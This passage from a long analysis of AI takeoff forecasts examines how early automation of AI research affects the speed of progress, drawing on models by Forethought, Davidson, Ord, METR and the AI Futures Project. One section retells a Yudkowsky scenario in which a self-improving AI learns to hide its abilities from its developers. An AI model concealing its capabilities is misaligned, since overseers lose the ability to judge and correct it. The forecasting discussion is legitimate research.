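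Ord also uses *r*, but as an exponent. The capability measure, *A*, changes at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power *r*. In Ord's version, which holds compute fixed and has no separate input for experiments, *r* is 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but they give different values elsewhere. Forethought's middle values give 1.2 on the first definition and would give 1.05 on Ord's, with *λα* in place of *λ*. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

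### Estimates of r

*r* is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

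The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval was entirely above 1 only for language models, where it ran from 1.07 to 3.21. The widest interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71. Papers in one field also don't include ideas borrowed from another. For example, the transformer uses a kind of shortcut between layers inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

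Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve if these estimates held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. Their averages across the three fields are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

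A *λ* of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in each other's way. With Forethought's value of 0.6 and the same *r* of about 1.4, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of one and a half. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on *λ*.

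The calculation also ignores limits on compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute has two-thirds of the weight in research. If that is right and compute stays fixed, their estimates of *r* must be divided by three, which gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

Forethought starts from similar data on computer vision, with an *r* of 1.4, but ends up above 1 after a series of adjustments:

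| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable, as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Software improvements made before full automation | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, and the result is so close to 1 that different guesses would reverse the conclusion. Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

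The last adjustment concerns early automation. Forethought assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, losing about 0.17 for each tenfold improvement. Three tenfold improvements by 2030 would lower it by 0.5. But that estimate assumes the recent pace of software progress, which early automation would increase. In the four-year example, early automation left software 7.5 times further along at full automation. By the same rule, that would lower *r* by another 0.15, from 1.2 to about 1.05, which is just high enough that software progress could still accelerate.

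### Three years of progress in one

Forethought combined its range for *r* with ranges for the other inputs and ran many simulations. In these simulations, full automation means replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies labor by 900 but speeds up progress by much less, because parallel workers duplicate effort and compute doesn't grow. With the middle values above, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and their faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of 15 times as fast.

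Surveys of AI researchers suggested that fully automating AI research would speed up progress by 10 to 28 times. Forethought chose a more cautious middle value of 8 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a range from 2 to 32, because earlier AI systems might already have made the easy gains. It also estimated that software could improve by a factor of between a million (10^6) and ten quadrillion (10^16) before reaching its limits.

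The simulations gave about a 60% chance that software alone would bring more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means the amount that hardware and software together have recently produced in a year. Three years of progress would multiply effective compute by a thousand.

Most of the 60% seems to come from the initial speed-up rather than from acceleration afterwards. Since software accounts for half of recent progress, three years of total progress means six years of software progress, so the pace has to average six times the recent one. Forethought spread its guesses for the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, which puts about 60% of the probability above 6. Ten years of progress, by contrast, usually requires progress to keep accelerating for some time. The chance of a three-year leap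 therefore depends heavily on how much faster research becomes at full automation, and early automation makes that number hard to interpret.

### Measuring from a later starting point

Forethought's main simulation jumps from the 2020–2024 pace of progress straight to full automation, with no AI help in between. Greenblatt corrects for this by using a smaller initial speed-up, measured against the AI systems available about eight months before full automation. With Greenblatt's own guesses for the other inputs, the first year after full automation brings about 2.5 years of progress.

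This correction applies only to Forethought's model. The AI Futures Project's model gives a similar figure, a little over two years, without the correction, in a run where software progress falls just short of sustaining its own acceleration.

Greenblatt describes the correction as ad hoc, and it can easily mislead. In the four-year example, research was running at twice the human pace eight months before full automation and at ten times the human pace afterwards, so the corrected speed-up would be ten divided by two, or 5. But the first year after full automation brings ten years of progress at the human pace. Entering 5 into a model that counts progress at the human pace would miss half of that progress. The correction gives the right amount of progress only if problems have become so much harder that the earlier systems' help just kept research at its old pace.

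In the interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt expects full automation around 2030 or 2031, with a median guess of four or five years of progress in the year after it. This overall forecast is higher than the earlier figure, which came from a discussion of what would happen without sustained acceleration. Five years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took about a thousand times as much computation to train. To make that much progress in a year without more chips, automated researchers would have to match all the software improvements that people made in those years, then improve software enough to make up for the thousandfold increase in computation.

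Forethought also ran a version of its model, called "gradual boost", in which AI starts to help before full automation. At first, AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress. Its contribution then grows steadily over five years to the full speed-up. Because this version starts earlier, Forethought removed the deduction for earlier improvements, which raised the middle value of *r* from 1.2 to 1.7. For the same reason, it put the limits of software a thousand times further away.

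| Progress from software alone | Main version | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 24% |

The chance of ten years' progress in one year nearly doubles in the gradual version, although early help might have been expected to reduce it. Forethought attributes this to that version's higher *r* and more distant limits, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of early automation itself. The versions differ even at the same level of software. When software in the gradual version has improved a thousandfold, *r* has fallen only to about 1.3, while the main version starts from that level with an *r* of 1.2.

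Greenblatt also objects to the length of the buildup. A five-year buildup is so gradual that the one-time speed-up from full automation disappears. If most of the increase came in the last year or two, as the arithmetic of the last tasks suggests, full automation would still bring a noticeable jump.

### When r is below 1

Full automation could greatly speed up progress even if *r* is below 1, because the initial jump in research labor happens anyway and the pace only falls afterwards. We can use Forethought's equation to work out how much progress a company makes before the pace falls very far. The table assumes, as Forethought does, that software has recently been doubling every three months. It holds *r* and the number of chips fixed, and shows the first year's software gains as the equivalent number of years of total AI progress at the recent pace.

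| *r* | Initial speed-up of 4 | Initial speed-up of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.8 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |

When *r* is low, halving the initial speed-up reduces progress by less than half, because a faster start reaches harder problems sooner and loses some of its advantage by the end of the year. The same effect limits how much early automation can shrink the jump.

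Greenblatt's other reason is that additional chips become more valuable. AI companies have tripled their staff each year, but new hires take time to train, the best candidates are already taken, and large teams are hard to coordinate. Greenblatt estimates that this growth helps only as much as making existing employees about 1.3 times as fast. After full automation, a company can use new chips to run more AI researchers and to train better ones. Roughly fourfold growth in compute each year would then increase research labor far more than hiring does now. But compute may be growing more slowly by then, because companies cannot raise their spending at the present rate forever.

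Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, combines the faster growth in researchers with the feedback from better software. If growing compute brings one unit of software progress, the improved AI researchers bring a further *r* units, those improvements bring *r*² more, and so on. When *r* is below 1 the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

so at an *r* of 0.5 the feedback doubles the pace, and at 0.8 it makes it five times as fast. Davidson's quick guesses for all the inputs give software progress 3.3 times as fast as today's. If half of all progress comes from software and the hardware half is unchanged, total progress is about 2.1 times as fast.

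Part of that gain should arrive before full automation. Suppose *r* is 0.6, so the complete feedback loop multiplies the pace by 2.5. If the loop is half as strong because AI does only part of the research, it already multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. Full automation then adds a factor of about 1.75, which is smaller than the tenfold jump in the first example, and some of that increase could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in progress.

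A more skeptical view is that even full automation would bring little speed-up. Today's language models can reason very quickly, perhaps hundreds of times faster than people, but they acquire deep new skills mainly when a company trains the next version. A human researcher who needs an unfamiliar kind of mathematics can learn it in a few months. If a model can't gain such a skill until the next version is trained, it might do every part of a researcher's job and still be no faster at research that depends on a long series of new skills. It would quickly finish the routine improvements, and progress would then return to roughly its old pace until somebody invented a faster way for AI to learn.

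If this is right, early automation removes even more of the jump, because earlier models are best at routine improvements. One reply is that a system with this limitation has automated perhaps 98% of AI research but not the most important part, finding new methods. Another is that AI systems good enough to take current methods to their limits would probably be good enough to find better ones. The second reply seems plausible but not certain. AI companies have strong reasons to work on faster learning, and automated researchers could run many attempts at once, but abundant labor doesn't guarantee a new idea by any particular date.

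### Acceleration before full automation

In the models so far, acceleration begins at full automation. In the analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, it could begin earlier, while people are still doing some of the research, though they estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration either, if improvements had become too hard to find or compute too scarce. Acceleration can also stop after it starts, because the strength of the feedback changes over time.

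How far progress can accelerate depends partly on what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from an AI system to its improved successor. Equations like Forethought's treat time as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In these equations, if *r* stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good within a finite time, though hardly anyone thinks this would literally happen. Real improvements arrive in steps, some of which take months.

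Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks toward zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. How much capability rises in each generation matters much less, as long as the rises don't add up to a finite limit. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, capability may grow faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

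Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, computers are infinitely fast. But if no doubling can take less than six months, only four doublings happen in those four years, and computers are 16 times as fast as at the start.

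An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Better methods for the main training run take months to produce results, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. AI may shorten all of these times, though probably not to zero. Forethought also simulated companies using some of their software gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. This changed the probabilities by no more than two percentage points, so training time may not matter much for a leap of three or ten years, even if it rules out an infinite one.

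Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, capability grows at a steady exponential rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of research gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once AI does all the work and the rounds can't get much shorter, growth settles at a new, much higher exponential rate, then eventually levels off as improvements run out.

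On this account, the acceleration happens mostly during early automation and ends roughly when automation is complete, so whether anyone experiences a jump depends on how long the acceleration takes. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, partly because capability measurements alone can't show whether an explosion is under way. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be faster than exponential, but it wouldn't have to reach an infinite value at any date. Progress could be hard to manage even if it didn't accelerate. At a steady ten times the human pace, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

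## Why is the effect of earlier models hard to isolate?

The ideal test of early automation's effect would compare two histories that start with the same chips, researchers and algorithms and differ only in whether AI companies use their models for research. Nobody can run that experiment, so forecasters simulate the two histories or compare recent progress with older progress. Both methods require them to choose a start date and a baseline, and those choices can change the answer as much as new evidence does.

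### When to start counting

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives two sets of probabilities for the length of takeoff, both assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. One set is for the time it takes AI to go from being able to perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to 100%, and the other is for the same interval in AI research alone.

| Length of takeoff | Counting tasks in the whole economy | Counting tasks in AI research |
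|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Changing the starting point lowers the chance of a takeoff in under a year by 15 percentage points. Davidson would have raised that chance by as much, to 40%, if AGI needed 100,000 times less computation than the central guess.

Takeoff looks faster when measured across the whole economy than when measured in AI research, because Davidson expects AI to take over AI research first. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would already be fast. A measurement that starts when AI does a fifth of AI research includes the slower period before that.

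The apparent effect of early automation also depends on the starting point. In the earlier simple calculation, going from 20% to 100% automation of AI research took 7.5 years without early automation's help and three years with it, a factor of 2.5. If the period instead starts when AI does 40% of the research, which is Davidson's higher guess for the point where AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it takes about 5.6 years without that help and 1.7 with it, a factor of 3.3. The later start makes early automation look more powerful, even though it leaves out some of the time early automation saved.

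The gap in automation between AI research and other work could become much wider. Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that the leading companies' real goal is to automate their own work, and that they work on other jobs mainly to earn money or attract investors. If so, they use each new ability in AI research as soon as they can, and automation there advances fairly steadily. A teacher or a novelist might see little change until the companies finish automating AI research and turn to other work, when change could come quickly. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

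An AI researcher and a teacher could then live through the same takeoff and disagree about whether it was slow. Paleka offers this as a guess, and is unsure whether the automation of AI research itself will be smooth throughout. The need for revenue also makes the guess less likely to be right, since a company that sells its models to law firms has a reason to make them good at law.

### What counts as normal speed

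A progress multiplier of 2 means little without a baseline. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses the same company without AI models from after 2024 as its baseline. If the company would need five weeks without those models to make as much algorithmic progress as it makes in one week with them, the multiplier is 5. The comparison assumes that the company adds little computing power in either case. The definition leaves out hardware, so overall progress usually speeds up by less than the multiplier.

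The same progress can correctly be reported as different speed-ups, depending on the baseline. Forethought used the average pace from 2020 to 2024, while other people compare this year with last year. Suppose a company makes 10 units of progress in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Its pace in 2026 is three times that of 2024, 2.4 times the average of the two earlier years, and twice that of 2025.

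Accounts of AI acceleration at Anthropic use different baselines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) instead gave the baseline for this comparison as "a year ago". Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which compares the company's pace with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

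*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't easily redo the analysis with their own baseline, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even a perfect comparison with the past would not give the progress multiplier, because more than AI use changed. In the example, the company had more chips and staff in 2026 than in 2024, and its problems had become harder. We can observe the 30 units of progress made with AI in 2026, but not what people would have made alone that year. AI doubled the pace if they would have made 15 units, and quadrupled it if harder problems would have held them to 7.5. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by also requiring that automation, rather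 than extra compute or other inputs, plausibly explains the acceleration.

Estimates of past multipliers are also uncertain. In 2026, the AI Futures Project compared AI progress with its scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The speed-up from AI was well behind the scenario's schedule, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start.

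### Counting the same help twice

Once AI has started to speed up research, recent trends already include its effect. A forecaster who extends a recent trend and then adds a speed-up from AI may count some of that effect twice.

The AI Futures Project found this problem in its own model, which estimates how quickly AI abilities, such as METR's time horizon, improve as effective compute grows. The model used to assume that the current growth in effective compute was what people would achieve without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped this assumption because AI had begun to contribute to that growth. Keeping it would have made the forecast dates earlier.

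Suppose that people alone would raise effective compute tenfold a year, but with AI's help it grows 18-fold, which is 1.25 tenfold steps. If the time horizon doubles three times a year, each tenfold step brings 2.4 doublings. A forecaster who ignores AI's help attributes all three doublings to a single tenfold step. When the simulation then includes AI's help, it takes 1.25 steps a year at three doublings each, or 3.75 doublings a year. Simulated progress is therefore a quarter faster than actual progress, and 12 more doublings appear to need 3.2 years instead of 4.

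Anyone who updates Davidson's 2023 simulation risks counting AI's help with research twice. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the simulation originally predicted AGI in 2040, and that more recent data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The original growth rates came from years when AI did almost none of the research. Rates from 2026 would already include a good deal of AI help, and the simulation would add that help again.

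Extending the observed trend without adding anything for AI's help avoids double counting. But it assumes that AI will never help more than it does now, which is odd if AI has been helping more each year.

A recent trend can also include temporary boosts that have nothing to do with automation. In December 2025, Kokotajlo noted that progress on several benchmarks had been faster since 2024. Kokotajlo thought a very plausible explanation was that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They could not keep expanding it at that rate once it took up most of their training compute, so progress would slow again. If early automation were the cause, one would expect progress to keep speeding up. METR's later assessment partly supports Kokotajlo's explanation. Lorica reports that METR credits AI with most of the current acceleration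 at Anthropic but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

### Arrival date and length of takeoff

It can be misleading to ask how early automation affects the length of takeoff while holding the arrival date of superintelligence fixed, as an old dispute shows.

Christiano argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff means "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner." People who expect a slow takeoff and people who expect a fast one agree that superintelligence would transform the world, but they disagree about how much AI will change the world before then. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, AI will have changed the world far more by 2035 in a slow takeoff.

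In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that the date when superintelligence becomes reachable differs between the two views. The date depends on how intelligence responds to more research and computing power, which is what the two sides disagree about. On Yudkowsky's graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, then climbs gradually and peaks later. For example, a fast takeoff might go from almost no impact to superintelligence in 2036, while a slow one might begin in 2035 and end in 2045. The slow takeoff still has more impact before superintelligence, but for most of the decade it has less impact than the fast one.

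Yudkowsky seems right that the date when takeoff ends isn't fixed, but it doesn't follow that slow takeoffs end later. Whether they do depends partly on early automation of AI research, which can make takeoff more gradual but also make it end sooner.

In the four-year example from the previous section, early help brought full automation forward from four years to 2.25. Suppose we fix the arrival date at four years anyway. The company makes one human-pace year of progress in the first year and two in the second. If its pace then stays at four times the human pace, it makes eight more in the last two years, for a total of 11. Full automation must therefore need 11 human-pace years of work in this world, instead of four. Comparing it with the original world without early help mixes the effect of early automation with the effect of a much harder problem.

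Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether weaker systems would matter much. Christiano expected an extremely capable AI to come after a slightly worse version that was almost as useful. Yudkowsky replied that a system can share 95% of its successor's technology and have less than 10% of its impact, and gave chimpanzees and humans as an example. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky still thought the human case showed that a small change in design could make a system much more general.

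In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a company uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The company then lets the next generation work on itself. The result is much better at AI design, so the excited developers give it ten times the computing power, and it soon learns to hide its abilities from them. The earlier models help with research, but only modestly until the last few steps. The use of AI in research today is therefore compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff, and how fast that help grows is better evidence than whether it exists.

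Comparing simulations by arrival date has a similar problem. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, simulations that automate coding early tend to have faster takeoffs. The feedback loop was at least as strong as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that automated coding in 2027. One reason is that some of the model's assumptions make AI more helpful both before and after coding is automated. The forecasters also linked how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at research taste. So comparing early and late arrivals in these simulations would not isolate the effect of early automation, because the early arrivals also have more helpful AI afterwards.

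Kokotajlo doubts that early arrival and fast takeoff are linked. If full automation arrives late, vast computing power may be available by then, and the methods that first achieve automation may be wasteful and easy to improve. Both would make a late takeoff very fast.

### Five years' difference from changing the model

*Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to reach each later milestone without AI and with a fixed amount of compute. They then ran a simulation that shortened those times using a multiplier that grows along the way.

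| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

Four years of human work takes about four months because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during that work. The superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but its multiplier is only 5 because coding is only part of the research. The estimates of human time are very uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years for the last step.

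The December 2025 model replaced this method with a continuous simulation, which the AI Futures Project divides into three stages. The first stage ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate when that will happen, the forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon, then adjust it for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. In the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher, which happens faster if automated coding helps a lot or if the AI already has good taste when the stage begins. The third stage runs from full automation to superintelligence. It can last a few months, or progress can stall until more computing power arrives.

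In the third stage, more coding labor helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips, so a fast takeoff usually needs better research taste. With the model's median settings, better taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, and each doubling of AI's speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings took less time.

With the forecasters' median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, or in September 2028 if the time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate. The new model predicted December 2031, roughly three to five years later. About two years of the five-year difference came from earlier AIs speeding up AI research less in the new model.

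The forecasters made two kinds of mistake. They assumed that a lasting doubling of research effort would cause a lasting doubling of software's growth rate, but the boost to growth fades if each improvement is harder than the last. They also overestimated how much AIs weaker than the superhuman coder would speed up research. In the old model, an AI halfway to the superhuman coder in effective compute also provided half the speed-up, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If the multiplier rises from 1 to 5, it is about 2.2 at the halfway point. In the new model, most of the speed-up comes later. A bug accounted for about half of the gap between the old and new estimates of this intermediate speed-up, and the choice of curve accounted for the rest.

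The other three years came about equally from revised estimates of the model's inputs, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments, which the old model had left out. Early automation was therefore the largest source of the delay, and very little of that came from new evidence about AI. The group said at the time that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new data had.

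### The forecasts since then

The forecasts soon shifted back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been doubling faster than they expected. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

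In August, the group added a method based directly on early automation. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts 1 to get the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a gain that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 when AI can replace the coding staff. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so AI would be able to replace the coding staff in spring 2028.

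The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo chose 2 after considering, among other things, a METR study that found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic employees whose answers averaged 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, a present speed-up of 1.2 gives spring 2029 and one of 4 gives autumn 2027.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made the simulated company retrain its models before it could benefit from better algorithms, which slowed takeoff somewhat. This change was more a correction to the simulation, which had left out a well-known step, than a response to evidence.

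The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of this happening so soon. The forecasters all now expect AI that can replace every human researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

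The same 1.7 gives quite different dates for full automation depending on how it is used. Keeping only the simulations that matched it gave a median date of February 2027. Also requiring AI's speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May moved the date later, because AI's help then had to be growing more slowly than in most of the simulations that matched the November figure. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the trend in employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

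The February date deserves the least trust. The simulations that pass the filter were unlikely under a model that had failed to predict the observation. In the typical simulation that passed, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, filtering its simulations won't fix the structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion.

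### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Project's December model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) has eight. His main objection to the larger model was that it depends too much on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that one parameter could move the predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

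In Kwa's model, software *S* improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* *C*^*ζ* *S*^(1 − *β*)

This is close to Forethought's equation, but *L* is human labor only, compute *C* grows over time, *α* replaces *λα*, and *ζ* measures how much compute matters. Dividing by 1 − *f* applies the simple multiplier to human labor. The share *f* of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Raising *f* from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of between about 4.5 and 67.

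Kwa was deliberately cautious in assuming that AI never automates quite all of the work, that its help on some tasks can't make up for slow progress on others, and that research taste isn't a separate skill. Even so, in the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research around 2032. That date depends most on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI automates more tasks. It depends little on the weight given to labor relative to compute, because both grow quickly.

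So a big simplification leaves the approximate date unchanged, but it may change the estimated effect of early automation on progress. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. With the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, *f* is 0.375 and *α* is about 0.21. Labor is then 1.6 times as productive, but software progress is only about 10% faster. At 99% automation, labor is 100 times as productive and progress is about 2.6 times as fast. Most of the growth in research output in this model comes from compute.

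These values are hard to reconcile with METR's later assessment of Anthropic. At the midpoint values, AI could make software progress 1.7 times as fast only if it made labor about 12 times as productive, which would require it to do 92% of the work. Even with the highest weight on labor in Kwa's range, AI would have to do about 78%. By Anthropic's own figure, AI did 26% of the work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, although it also helped with much of the rest. Either labor matters more than Kwa assumed, or something other than automation accounts for part of the acceleration.

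We can't yet isolate the effect of earlier models using past data. Kwa wanted to test the model on the years before 2026 but concluded that this probably wasn't feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

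## How much do the models of 2025 and 2026 speed up AI research?

AI companies publish many figures on how much their models help with research, but the speed-up can be small even when a figure is impressive. For example, AI might write most of a company's code but complete few research tasks without help. Each researcher might also get much more done while overall AI progress speeds up only slightly.

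Suppose researchers spend half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI starts to write 80% of the code. Coding then takes two hours instead of four, including the time to write the remaining 20%, instruct the AI and check its work. A day's work now takes six hours, so each researcher gets 1.33 times as much done. If software progress depends equally on labor and on compute for experiments, and compute stays the same, software improves about 1.15 (√1.33) times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and hardware for the other half, overall progress speeds up by only about 8%.

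### Code and researchers' output

AI wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026. The company also reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, tries to estimate how much this raises a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, their output has grown by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

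A different elasticity barely changes the answer. At 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers would move most of their time from coding to other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, and the time this freed for other work would still raise their output 2.75-fold. At an elasticity of 3, they would code nearly all day, so producing eight times as much code would require AI to make coding only about four times as fast, and their output would rise about 3.1-fold.

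The eightfold figure is the weak point, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, researchers' output has only about doubled.

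People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on each other. Redwood Research similarly guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

Code that works may still not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

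### Tasks completed without help

In August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's work with only high-level supervision. If that work took no human time and AI helped with nothing else, researchers would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast as without AI. The real gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or much larger, because AI also speeds up work that people supervise closely.

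OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This shows that staff used agents heavily, but not that their output quadrupled, because an hour of agent time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's.

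Some of the models' help is visible in how OpenAI's researchers work. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers had much more compute too.

People still directed much of the work. They had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

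In January, agents at OpenAI mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, researchers were also using them much more for technical help and monitoring runs. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

These success rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The rise in the rates understates the agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length, and overstates it if researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at.

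Some evidence suggests that models are acquiring research taste. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, though only in some situations. In an early proof of concept, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, but one accepted paper doesn't show how often such a system would succeed. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

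The newest models also fall short on ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Trials and surveys

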